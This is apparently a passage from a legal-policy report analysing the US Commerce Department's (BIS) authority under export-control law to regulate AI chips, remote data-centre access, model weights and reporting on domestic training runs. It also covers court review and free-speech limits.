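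Suppliers' records may be the most useful source. Because indirect access counts, a careful supplier needs to know whether a data centre's customers are training models for Chinese companies or providing models to them. Katten advises operators to have customers declare in writing what they use the computing power for, including model training. BIS could then demand the supplier's records when investigating a suspicion. Asking customers about their uses might also reveal which D:5 companies receive models from them, although the rule does not require a list of recipients of weights.

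The two reports that go directly to BIS are conditions for avoiding a licence, like most of the reports it required earlier. The supplier of a Malaysian data centre files each month because it would otherwise have to apply for a licence. The reports are therefore easy to defend under the Act, and BIS could extend them without much legal difficulty. For example, it could exempt American companies in the five countries only if the recipient reports any training run above 10²⁵ operations at the site. BIS would then receive reports on actual training runs, but a company could avoid reporting by training in Norway or Texas.

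### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". It already restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, and it presents the new control as a way to stop them from getting the same computing power remotely. WilmerHale disagrees, writing that the rule "appears to assert an expansion" of BIS's authority under the Act, because it regulates a service that foreign companies provide and not only the export of chips.

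BIS has a strong legal basis for restricting a supplier's shipments of new chips. The chips are items, they cross a border, and BIS has long restricted exports according to what the recipient will do with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), issued the same month, cites the agency's power under section 4813(a) to list dangerous end uses and restrict exports for those uses. BIS can apply this part of the rule without claiming that the Chinese customer receives an export, so it does not have to contradict the 2009 opinion.

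A change of use after delivery is harder for BIS to regulate, but the Act's definition of an in-country transfer includes a change in an item's end use or end user. If a data centre reassigns 1,000 chips from European companies to a Chinese company, the end user has changed, so BIS can regulate the reassignment even though the chips have not moved.

The data centre could reply that it remains the end user because it still owns and operates the chips and sells computing power. If every new tenant were a new end user, a busy cloud server would undergo dozens of in-country transfers a day, which is hard to reconcile with what BIS told the industry for years. BIS can answer that it requires a licence only for changes to a prohibited use, so the number of other transfers does not matter. That reading seems reasonable when a customer takes over a large block of chips for months, but it is less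 convincing when a customer's work runs for a few minutes at a time on whatever machines are free.

The 90-day deadline has the weakest basis. If the Norwegian data centre has served the same Chinese customer on the same chips since 2024, no chip has been exported and the chips are used as before. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the operator would violate by continuing. This may be why BIS threatened future restrictions, since it can refuse to license new chips for a company without proving that the company broke the law.

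BIS's claim that the 2023 control already required a licence whenever a Chinese company was the main user is also doubtful. BIS advises companies that have been "in violation" of the control, as it now reads it, to disclose this voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier data-centre deals "significant but contestable". BIS's May 2025 statement on AI training applied only where the supplier knew of a link to weapons or military intelligence. If BIS's current reading were right, a licence would have been required in many cases without that link, and the May 2025 statement was an obvious place to say so.

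BIS could not have avoided these problems by using its power over US persons' activities, because foreign companies own many of the data centres it wants to control. It can reach a foreign operator anywhere by regulating the chips, as long as they are subject to the EAR.

For hosted AI models, the rule gives little support to the theory behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic. BIS restricted the supply and use of the chips rather than declaring that using a computer remotely is an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the old cloud opinions but does not entirely overturn them. A Chinese company can still rent 100 H100s from a large Norwegian data centre, and neither party needs a licence for the service.

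### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS the missing authority through the Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate remote access to items as well as their export, reexport and transfer. BIS could then license remote access and punish people who provided it unlawfully.

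The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. A Senate version has sponsors from both parties: David McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons. According to WilmerHale, the bill had not become law as of 18 November. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

BIS had pressed for the bill, and WilmerHale infers that the agency thought the law had to change. BIS's support is better evidence than the House vote alone, because BIS knows its own powers and had told the industry for years that computing services were outside the EAR. But an agency may reasonably ask Congress to confirm a power it expects companies to challenge. BIS's support suggests that it saw a serious legal risk, and a court would still have to decide what the existing Act allows.

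The bill would help BIS most where the November rule is weakest. If remote access were itself a regulated event, BIS could require existing data centres to get licences without having to find a shipment or a change of use. It could also make some licences conditional on reports on foreign customers' large training runs.

A smaller bill, the Cloud Security Act, deals only with reporting. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June 2026, and it would let cloud companies voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse of their services, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said that American companies needed "legal clarity" to do this. One likely obstacle is the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law that generally stops cloud providers from volunteering customers' records to the government. If companies need legislation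 to report voluntarily, BIS would have to explain how requiring reports on customers' training runs is consistent with that privacy law.

### Comments and legal challenges

BIS put the rule into effect before taking comments, as the Act allows. Morrison Foerster gives the comment deadline as 19 January 2027, while Greenberg Traurig gives 18 January, which is 60 days after publication but a federal holiday. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects for comment.

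Jones Day and Holland & Knight, both writing on 1 December 2026, mention no lawsuit against the rule. An operator with existing Chinese customers has the most immediate reason to bring one, because by 17 February it must stop serving them, obtain a licence or risk losing access to new chips.

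## Training runs and weight transfers that stay inside the United States

The November 2026 rule covers chips in foreign data centres, so it does not affect a developer that trains in the United States. Suppose an American company trains a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on its own chips in Texas. Only US citizens can open or copy the weights, the company gives nobody else a copy, and it uses the model only for its own research. Under the current EAR, the company needs no licence and has nothing to report. BIS could change that without new legislation only if the Act already gives it power over what the company is doing.

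### What is missing in the Texas case

BIS has jurisdiction over the weights, and as Cremean points out, the rules on end users and end uses apply even to unlisted American items. But those rules have no effect on a file that stays where it is. The table shows what each power requires and which of those requirements the Texas case does not meet.

| Power | What it requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
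| Export | The item leaves the United States | The weights stay in Texas |
| Deemed export | Someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person | Everyone with access is a citizen |
| Reexport | The item goes from one foreign country to another | No foreign country is involved |
| In-country transfer | The item's use or user changes within a foreign country | Texas is not in a foreign country |
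| US persons' activities | The work relates to one of six listed subjects | The company is a US person, but its work has no known link to a weapon or a foreign service |
| Compliance measures | BIS has already established a control | BIS no longer has a special control on weights |
| Necessary information | BIS needs the information to carry out the export-control part of the Act | Possibly nothing, depending on how a court reads "necessary" |

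The chips used in domestic training runs do not give BIS authority over those runs either. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, but bringing one into the United States is not an export or a reexport, and putting it to a new use there is not an in-country transfer.

### Weapons and the missing word "foreign"

The power over US persons' activities applies to them "wherever located", including inside the United States. Section 4812(a)(2) uses the word "foreign" for intelligence services and maritime nuclear projects, but not for chemical or biological weapons. Section 4813(d) requires a licence for activities that "may support" the design or development of the listed weapons. BIS could argue that training a model capable of helping someone design a pathogen may support a biological weapon, even if the developer and all its users are American.

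Congress may well have left the word out on purpose, since an American who helps build a nerve agent in Ohio is as dangerous as one who does it abroad. But the activity must also relate to "specific" weapons, and the Texas company has no weapon in mind and no customer who might build one. BIS's current rule applies only when a person knows that her work may assist a weapon. BIS could avoid the knowledge requirement by issuing a public notice, as it did for Chinese chip factories in 2022, but there it could at least name a country whose weapons programmes might use the chips.

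The policy statement in 50 U.S.C. 4811 is another obstacle, because it ties export controls to military or foreign-policy reasons for restricting exports. A report on a model that never leaves the United States serves those purposes only indirectly, if at all.

BIS would have a better argument if it dropped the compute threshold and required reports only from developers whose own tests showed that a model gave substantial help with a biological weapon. The test result would connect the model to a listed subject, which a count of operations cannot do. But the result still would not identify a specific weapon, and BIS would usually learn about the model only after training.

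### Changing one fact at a time

If the company hires a French engineer on a work visa, a deemed export occurs only when she first opens or copies the weights. Today this normally needs no licence, because the weights are EAR99. If BIS restored a worldwide control at 10²⁶ operations, she could open checkpoints freely until the run passed that threshold, which at a steady pace would be halfway through. After that, the company would need a licence or an exception to give her access to new checkpoints.

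Suppose instead that the team remains entirely American but the company sends a copy of the weights to another American company in Ohio. This is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, however powerful the model is or poor the recipient's security. The sender could be liable if it knew that the recipient would send the weights abroad without a required licence. But few exports of general-purpose weights now need a licence, so the sender would seldom be assisting a violation. BIS could not use this liability to build a register of domestic recipients.

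The result is the same if the Ohio company has a Japanese parent. The U.S. Code (2020) treats a company as a foreign person if it is not incorporated in the United States or organized to do business there. A subsidiary incorporated in Ohio is therefore not a foreign person, whoever owns it. An export occurs later if the subsidiary sends the weights to Tokyo or lets a visiting Japanese engineer open them.

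The repealed 1979 law defined "export" to include a transfer inside the United States to "an embassy or affiliate of a controlled country." That might have covered a transfer to a subsidiary of a company owned by the Chinese state. Congress left this language out of the 2018 law, which makes it harder for BIS to argue that the new, more open-ended definition still covers such transfers.

In January 2025, BIS considered almost the same facts in Red Flag 28 and told cloud providers to ask about the customer's export plans, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains. BIS did not argue that handing the weights to a foreign company's American subsidiary was already an export. If it were, BIS would not have needed that question.

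Suppose the developer plans to serve European customers from a data centre in Ireland. It can approve the plan and lease the building without exporting the weights. The export happens when the first copy leaves Texas or perhaps, if the copy is properly encrypted, when the Irish server decrypts it. The developer generally needs no licence to export EAR99 weights, but it has to keep a record. If it instead keeps the weights in Texas and serves European customers over the internet, the better reading of the EAR is that it never exports the model.

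Under the plan, BIS could require developers to give notice 30 days before they first send a large model's weights abroad. It could justify this more easily than requiring a report on a model that will stay in the United States. But the notice would usually come after the training run had finished.

### Chinese customers renting chips in Texas

Section 744.24, the November 2026 control on remote access, does not apply if a Chinese company rents the chips in Texas, according to the National Law Review's reading of the rule's text. The section restricts only exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and BIS refers to foreign data centres in its note on customer checks and in the preamble. The rule covers data centres in "any destination worldwide", but a supplier that delivers American chips to a site in Texas has not exported them.

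A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Texas and perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, and neither party would need a licence for the rental. If it wanted 1,000 H100s in Norway, the data centre's operator or chip supplier would need a licence.

Chinese companies use American cloud providers. In January 2025, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, which created TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. He did not say how much of that computing took place in the United States.

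BIS may have left American data centres out of the rule because it can subpoena their owners and take them to court. According to Katten, the rule was aimed mainly at data centres in third countries. BIS would also have had trouble covering the American ones. If a new tenant at a data centre in Norway changes the end user of the chips there, BIS treats that as an in-country transfer, but the Act has no equivalent for a new tenant in Texas. The Remote Access Security Act could fill this gap if Congress passed it.

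The customer can still trigger the Act by downloading the finished weights to Beijing or copying a checkpoint there during the run, because the weights then leave the United States. A civilian company normally needs no licence to do this with a general-purpose model, now that BIS has removed entry 4E091. A company on the Entity List might need a licence for the download but not for the rental.

The cloud provider is also a US person. Once it knows that the model may assist a biological weapon or Chinese military intelligence, it needs a licence to provide the service. BIS's May 2025 guidance treats training models for Chinese companies as a warning sign, and Mondaq's summary applies this to data centres "wherever located". A provider in Texas therefore has the same reason to ask questions as an American provider in Norway.

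The existing control on supporting customers who work for military intelligence gives BIS its best basis for requiring reports on training inside the United States. That control applies wherever the chips are, so BIS would not have to treat renting them as an export. BIS could require American cloud companies to report when a customer headquartered in a D:5 country trains a large model, on the grounds that it needs the reports to find the customers the control covers. The Stored Communications Act might still limit what providers could disclose, and the reports would not cover American developers training for themselves.

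### Arguments for a wider domestic duty

Supporters of a wider duty could argue that, if BIS controlled weights again, almost every large laboratory would make deemed exports unless it deliberately avoided them. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, 30% were foreign nationals and 40 people could copy the weights. If the laboratory chose those 40 without regard to nationality, the chance that all were Americans or permanent residents would be about 0.7⁴⁰, or less than one in a million. With only 10 people, it would be about 3%. BIS could grant a general licence for these exports on condition that the laboratory report the model.

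That would cover most of the industry, but the Act requires an actual release to a foreign person, and employing foreign nationals is not enough. The Texas company, which lets only citizens open the weights, would still have nothing to report. BIS could try to presume that every large laboratory makes such releases, much as it presumes that certain chips are advanced when a foundry wants to export them. But the foundry presumption only classifies an item that the foundry is already exporting, while a presumption about laboratories would have to assume that an export took place.

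Another argument is that a duty to report training compute would add little work, because under 4E091 developers already had to know whether they had used 10²⁶ operations to tell whether their weights needed a licence. This is a good answer to complaints about the burden, but it does not show that BIS has the power to require reports. A company only has to classify its weights if it is going to export them, and it can normally do so without telling BIS. With 4E091 gone, the number of operations no longer affects the classification of a general-purpose model.

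BIS would do better to make later exports depend on earlier reports. It could require a licence to export any closed weights above 10²⁶ operations, then offer an exception to developers that had:

- notified BIS at least 30 days before training began;
- kept a list of everyone who received the weights, including American companies;
- agreed to give BIS the list before the first export.

A company that might want to use an Irish data centre in two years would have a strong reason to file before training. BIS could defend these terms because an exporter's earlier handling of the weights affects the risk of sending more copies abroad. BIS could thus learn about domestic training runs and domestic recipients without claiming that either was an export.

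However, the Texas company could ignore the offer if it never planned to export, and a company that missed the deadline could apply for an individual licence. BIS would also have to restore a licence requirement for weights first, because sending EAR99 weights to Ireland doesn't require an exception. BIS could attach similar terms to permission to export chips. Its programme for approved data centres, under which members would have needed permission for some training runs in the United States, would have suited this purpose. But according to Holland & Knight, BIS removed that programme in November 2026 together with the control on weights.

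The argument that best fits the Texas case is that an export of weights can happen too quickly for BIS to react. The 800 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example would take about 11 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and nobody could recall them. BIS could argue that it needs to know who holds such files before anyone tries to send them, and that its power to demand "necessary" information under section 4813(a)(8) therefore covers companies with no export plans.

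This is a serious argument, but it would apply equally to chip designs and any other controlled file on an American computer. The EAR do not generally require companies to register such files just because they could leave the country. The Arms Export Control Act, by contrast, expressly requires companies in the business of making weapons to register with the State Department, and State applies this even to manufacturers that never export. Congress has therefore put a domestic registration duty in one export-control law, but it did not include one for manufacturers in the Export Control Reform Act.

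If BIS had a worldwide control on weights in force, it could arguably use paragraph (8) to require a short report stating that a covered model exists and how its weights are secured. Without such a control, BIS would be collecting information about a domestic activity in case of an export that it does not restrict.

### BIS's September 2024 proposal

BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register, proposed a reporting duty that would have covered the Texas company. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which helps the government make sure that American industry can supply national defence, rather than the Export Control Reform Act. It would have applied to US citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States and companies organized under American law, including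 their foreign branches, even if no item moved and no foreigner was involved.

A company would have had to notify BIS by email each quarter if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, either of two activities:

- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with connections faster than 300 gigabits a second and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations a second.

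It takes roughly 100,000 H100s to reach the cluster threshold at 16-bit precision. A company with half that many could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days at 40% of peak speed, so BIS needed the separate threshold for training runs.

Notices would have been due in the middle of January, April, July and October. The notice on 15 April 2025 would have covered everything the company planned to do until 15 October, so BIS could have learned of a September run more than four months in advance. But if the company decided in late April to start a run in May, BIS might not have heard until July.

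BIS would then have sent the developer questions about the training and its security, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and the "ownership and possession" of the weights, with 30 days to answer. BIS could therefore have asked who else held copies, including American companies. A recipient of the weights that trained no large models and had no large cluster would not have had to file its own notice.

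After reporting an activity, a company with nothing new to report would have had to say so in each of the next seven quarters. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the survey would take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each.

BIS had already used the Defense Production Act to send developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. The proposed quarterly reports were meant to follow from that survey, but BIS does not appear to have finalized the proposal. President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal, Executive Order 14110, in January 2025, but the revocation did not change the Defense Production Act.

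### BIS's January 2024 proposal on cloud customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also proposed to collect information about foreigners who rent computers from American cloud companies. Its *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required the companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal would also have imposed monitoring and reporting duties and covered foreign resellers of American services.

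The AI part would have required a report when a transaction with a foreign customer could result in training a large model that might be useful for malicious cyber activity. BIS would therefore have learned about some Chinese training runs in Texas, which the November 2026 rule does not cover. An American company training a model for itself would not have had to report it.

The proposal was meant to carry out a 2021 order by President Trump, the White House's *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, which relied on IEEPA, the emergency-powers law. Comments closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed the proposal as not enacted in a copy from March 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed. The AI part also depended on Executive Order 14110, so it lost its presidential backing when Trump revoked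 that order, but his 2021 order on customer identity stayed in place.

### What BIS's choice of laws shows

BIS had good reasons to use the Defense Production Act in September 2024 even if it thought the Export Control Reform Act would also have worked. In Executive Order 14110, the President had directed Commerce to act under the Defense Production Act. That law's power to collect information is also broader and clearer than the Export Control Reform Act's, and it expressly covers reports and studies of industry.

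Still, BIS could have cited both laws, but it left the Export Control Reform Act off its list of legal authorities. In *SEC v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court held that courts should judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave, so agencies have a reason to name every law that might help. Export officials were also closely involved in the proposal. The assistant secretary for export administration signed it, and it borrowed the EAR's definition of "knowledge". Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS could have required the reports without first taking comments.

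Four months later, BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act to control weights, using the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it did not require reports on domestic training. That omission adds little to the evidence, because the September proposal was still pending and BIS did not need to request the same information twice.

The January proposal is better evidence about BIS's power over rented computing than about its power over domestic training runs. IEEPA was a natural choice for a programme against foreign hackers, but it also allowed BIS to ask about foreign customers without claiming that they received an export. This was consistent with what BIS had told cloud companies since 2009 and with its later support for the Remote Access Security Act. BIS has no comparable history of denying that it had power over domestic training runs, only a proposal in which it followed the President's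 instruction to use another law.

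## Court review, free speech and the exemption for informational materials

A company that thinks a federal agency has overstepped can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them. Congress exempted most of BIS's export-control work from the APA. If BIS used the Export Control Reform Act to make the Texas company report its training run, the company would need either a constitutional claim or proof that BIS had plainly broken a limit in the Export Control Reform Act.

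### What the exemption removes

Section 4821(a), in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), states that "the functions exercised under this subchapter shall not be subject to" most of the APA. The excluded sections include those that require agencies to seek public comment on new rules and allow courts to set aside an agency's action. Two exceptions mainly give companies a hearing before BIS penalizes them. The 1979 law had a similar exemption, as the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2002) shows.

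Section 4821(c) adds a political check by requiring the President to notify one committee in each house of Congress before amending the EAR, and to explain why. A letter to a single company does not amend the EAR, so it apparently requires no notice to Congress.

Courts can still hear constitutional claims despite section 4821's exemption from APA review. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Congress must be very clear to stop courts from hearing such claims, and section 4821 does not mention the Constitution. A company can also argue that BIS acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, but this is a much narrower claim than an ordinary APA challenge.

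| Complaint about BIS | Ordinary APA case | Case under the Export Control Reform Act |
|---|---|---|
| It misread the statute | The court decides what the statute means | The company wins only if the error is extreme |
| It got the facts wrong or explained itself badly | The court can set the action aside | Generally no review |
| It broke its own regulations | The court can set the action aside | Probably no review |
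| It violated the Constitution | Review available | Review available |

### The Changji Esquel case

The right-hand column largely follows a decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2020 BIS put Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, on the Entity List for using forced labour. The company denied the allegation and sued, arguing that section 4813(a)(2) lets BIS list foreign parties only for threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism, not for human-rights abuses.

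Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, the court's opinion, set out three things a challenger must show:

1. The law rules out ordinary review by implication, not expressly.
2. The challenger has no other way to get its claim reviewed.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke "a specific prohibition in the statute that is clear and mandatory".

The company failed on the third because nothing in the Act prohibited the listing. Section 4813(a)(16) lets BIS take "any other action as is necessary to carry out" the Act, and the Act's policy statement mentions human rights. The court called the company's claim "a Hail Mary pass" (a desperate long throw in American football) and also deferred to the government on foreign affairs and national security.

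Three other parts of the opinion matter for AI. The court refused to examine whether BIS had enough evidence. It also doubted that breaking a regulation could count as acting *ultra vires*, which weakens any challenge based on the EAR's own definitions, including several objections to the June 2026 order. Finally, it gave no weight to a pending bill that would have expressly granted the disputed power. A court would probably treat the Remote Access Security Act the same way if opponents of the November 2026 rule on remote access relied on it.

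*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) held that courts must interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. The "major questions" doctrine requires clear authority from Congress for powers of great importance, and Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect that an agency would therefore need new legislation before it could license AI models. Neither *Loper Bright* nor the doctrine may help challengers much here, because *Loper Bright* interpreted the APA, and the Supreme Court repeated in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that *ultra vires* claims rarely succeed.

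The Texas company's best statutory argument is that a report on purely domestic training is not "necessary to carry out" an export-control law. The company might well win on that argument under the APA, but under *Changji Esquel* it would have to find a clear prohibition, and the Act does not expressly bar BIS from asking about domestic activity. BIS might therefore be able to keep a reporting rule in force even if a court interpreting the Act independently would have found that BIS lacked the power to make it. Cremean likewise expects courts to uphold export-control decisions.

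The company could instead refuse to report and raise its objections when BIS tried to penalize it or prosecutors charged it. A criminal court would have to decide whether the rule was lawful before convicting anyone. But few companies would risk prosecution and a ban on exporting to avoid filing a report.

Strong evidence of harm does not justify an injunction if the legal claim is weak. In its suit over the June 2026 order, Legion LegalTech said its harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Changji Esquel argued that the factors other than the strength of its claim favoured an injunction, but the court said the company had not raised even a serious legal question.

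### What counts as informational material

Section 4813(b) is one of the few limits in the Act that might be clear enough for an *ultra vires* claim. According to the U.S. Code, BIS may not use the Act to "regulate or prohibit" the export, reexport or in-country transfer of any item that section 1702(b) of title 50 protects. That section is part of IEEPA, the emergency-powers law, and exempts four things from the President's powers:

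- personal communications that transfer nothing of value;
- donations such as food, clothing and medicine;
- information and informational materials;
- ordinary transactions for travel.

The President can override the protection for donations in some circumstances, but section 4813(b) contains no similar override for information.

Lawyers call the third exemption the Berman Amendment, after the congressman who proposed it in 1988. It covers information in any format, sold or given away, including publications, films, photographs, phonograph records, artworks and CD-ROMs. Section 4813(b) makes the exemption a limit on the Act under which BIS writes the EAR. The Harvard Law Review essay overlooks this section when it describes the exemption as a limit that IEEPA has and the EAR lack.

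Model weights plausibly count as information. The exemption lists CD-ROMs, which people also cannot read without a machine, so it matters little that people cannot read weights. The government would answer that the listed examples all carry finished content for someone to read, watch or hear, whereas weights are a working part of a machine. The Treasury's sanctions rules for Iran, which apply the same exemption, exclude software that is subject to the EAR. They also exclude material that does not yet exist when the parties make their deal, which would rule out most answers from a hosted model.

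Courts have sometimes read the exemption more broadly. In *TikTok v. Trump* (2020), a federal judge in Washington blocked a ban on new downloads of the video app, partly because the ban would probably restrict the exchange of informational materials among users. The government had imposed the ban under IEEPA, citing national security. By analogy, a restriction on a chatbot indirectly restricts the text its users receive.

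Legion cited the Berman Amendment in its suit, according to War on the Rocks. No court ruled on the point because Legion dropped its claims in July (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

### Exports outside the exemption

The exemption does not cover exports controlled under section 5 of the 1979 export law, which dealt with national security. It also excludes exports controlled under section 6, on foreign policy, but only if the control promotes US policy against terrorism or weapons proliferation. Nor does it cover acts that the espionage laws prohibit.

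Notes in the U.S. Code show that the 2018 Act repealed sections 5 and 6, but Congress did not update the exemption, which still refers to both. A challenger could argue that nothing can be controlled under a repealed law, so all information is now exempt. A court would be very reluctant to accept this argument, because it would stop BIS from controlling chip designs or missile blueprints even though the Act expressly covers technology and defines it as information.

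On the government's better reading, the exemption still excludes whatever the government could have controlled under sections 5 and 6 before their repeal. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that a law referring to a specific section of another law normally adopts that section as it stood when the referring law was enacted.

Under this reading, BIS would still have to show that its January 2025 control on weights also promoted non-proliferation. It gave regional stability as the main reason for the control, and that was a foreign-policy reason under the old law. BIS could point to its warnings about weapons of mass destruction, but a control that it justified only by economic competition would be harder to defend.

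For unpublished weights, the exemption is probably a weak defence against a control based on weapons risks. It is more promising for weights that BIS has not put on its control list. If BIS imposed a licence requirement on such weights by letter, a developer could argue that the requirement restricts ordinary information, though BIS would reply that the letter is a national-security control.

Published weights have the strongest claim to the exemption because they most resemble the publications on the list. At present the exemption seldom matters for them, because the EAR already exclude published material. It would become important if BIS narrowed that exclusion, because BIS cannot amend section 4813(b).

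The exemption could apply to a duty to report foreign recipients, since that might count as "regulating" the export of weights. But a developer that exports nothing could not rely on section 4813(b) to avoid a duty to report domestic training, because that duty does not regulate any export. This is so even though the lack of exports is the main reason to doubt BIS's authority.

### The encryption cases

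In the 1990s, two academics argued that export controls on encryption software violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. One was Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley who had written an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper on it with the source code, but the State Department, which then licensed encryption as a weapon, told him he needed a licence. According to Mark and Scher, Bernstein said he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm", discuss it at conferences or post it online.

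A federal district court ruled for him in 1996. President Clinton then moved most encryption controls to the Commerce Department. In his order, reproduced in the U.S. Code, he argued that the government controlled encryption software because of its "functional capacity, rather than because of any possible informational value".

A Ninth Circuit panel rejected this argument 2–1 in 1999. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, but it did not hold that all software is speech. It also held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials had almost unlimited discretion and faced no firm deadline or meaningful court review.

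The decision did not last. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, before a rehearing took place, the government relaxed its rules on published source code, and a district court dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. (Mark and Scher write that the government withdrew the case, but it was the court that withdrew its opinion, as Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024) notes.)

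Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Commerce told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained the code without a licence, but would need one to export the chapter electronically. He lost in the district court, which considered the code mainly functional.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. But it held that the government may regulate what code does if the rule serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back because the regulations had changed, and no ruling on the new ones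 appears to have followed. Unlike the *Bernstein* opinion, *Junger* is still good law in its circuit.

### From source code to weights

The reasoning in both cases depends on people being able to read source code. A cryptographer could study Snuffle on paper and learn how it worked, but nobody can do that with weights. This is a good reason to doubt that weights are speech. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

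According to Export Compliance Daily, G.S. Hans, a professor at Cornell Law School's First Amendment Clinic, told Commerce in 2024 that AI companies might still use *Bernstein* to challenge controls on weights because other courts have relied on its reasoning. The digital-rights group EFF, which represented Bernstein, argued in June 2026 that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as the old encryption controls. EFF based its argument largely on what people need in order to speak, and less on whether anyone can read the software.

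*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) also gives some support for protecting information that no one reads directly. The Supreme Court treated the sale of pharmacy data as speech, although companies analysed the data by computer. Researchers similarly use software to study weights, and learn things about a model that are not in its published description. The argument that a release of weights is part of scientific communication is fairly good for a university that includes a paper and training code, but poor for a company that sends an unpublished file to one paying customer, because the company is mostly delivering a product.

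Even if weights are not speech, the text people write with a model may be. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects such text, so a ban on access to a hosted model could restrict its users' speech. They would treat requiring government approval for open releases or API access as an administrative prior restraint, which courts permit if the procedure is fair. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly and carry the burden of proof, and that court review must be prompt.

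The exemption from the APA makes an ordinary challenge to a licence requirement very difficult, but it works against BIS in a free speech case, because the lack of court review was one of the defects the *Bernstein* panel identified. If a court decided that publishing weights is speech, BIS would have trouble defending a licence requirement that offers no prompt way to contest a refusal.

### Reporting and compelled speech

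A reporting duty leaves the developer free to train the model and share the weights, so it is much easier to defend than a ban. It could still be a prior restraint if BIS required developers to give notice 30 days before publishing weights and used that time to block publication. Notice after publication, or a report on a training run, would not raise that problem.

The developer could object instead that the government was forcing it to speak. Courts usually judge requirements that businesses disclose facts under the test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. *Zauderer* concerned misleading advertising by a lawyer, but in 2014 the D.C. Circuit applied the test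 to labels showing where meat came from.

*Zauderer* may not be the right test, because it deals with what companies must tell the public. Businesses routinely give the government confidential tax, safety and trade reports, including BIS's existing export reports, and courts seldom treat those as serious free-speech problems. But a company can still have a free-speech claim when it reports to an official. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social-media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The state planned to publish the reports, and the court thought the law forced companies to take positions on disputed questions.

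How a reporting rule fared would therefore depend on what it asked:

| Question to the developer | Likely objection | Strength of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| How many operations did the run use, and when did it start? | The report costs time and reveals trade secrets | Weak, if BIS keeps it confidential |
| Which companies hold copies of the weights? | The list exposes customers | Fairly weak for commercial customers |
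| Which individuals downloaded an open model? | The list discourages anonymous research and association | Stronger |
| What were the results of your safety tests? | The tests may be misleading | Weak if the company reports tests it has already run |
| Could your model cause a catastrophe? | The government is demanding an opinion on a disputed subject | Strong |

The government would also have to explain why it needed each answer. A short form about large training runs should meet that requirement easily. But satisfying the First Amendment would not settle whether Congress gave BIS the power to ask these questions.

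### Unpublished orders and due process

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking liberty or property without due process, which normally means notice and a chance to respond. BIS's private "is informed" letters notify only the recipient, and the licence requirement begins before the recipient has a hearing. Just Security objects that private directives leave the industry and the public unsure what threat the government is addressing, and Rozenshtein calls the June 2026 order "standardless".

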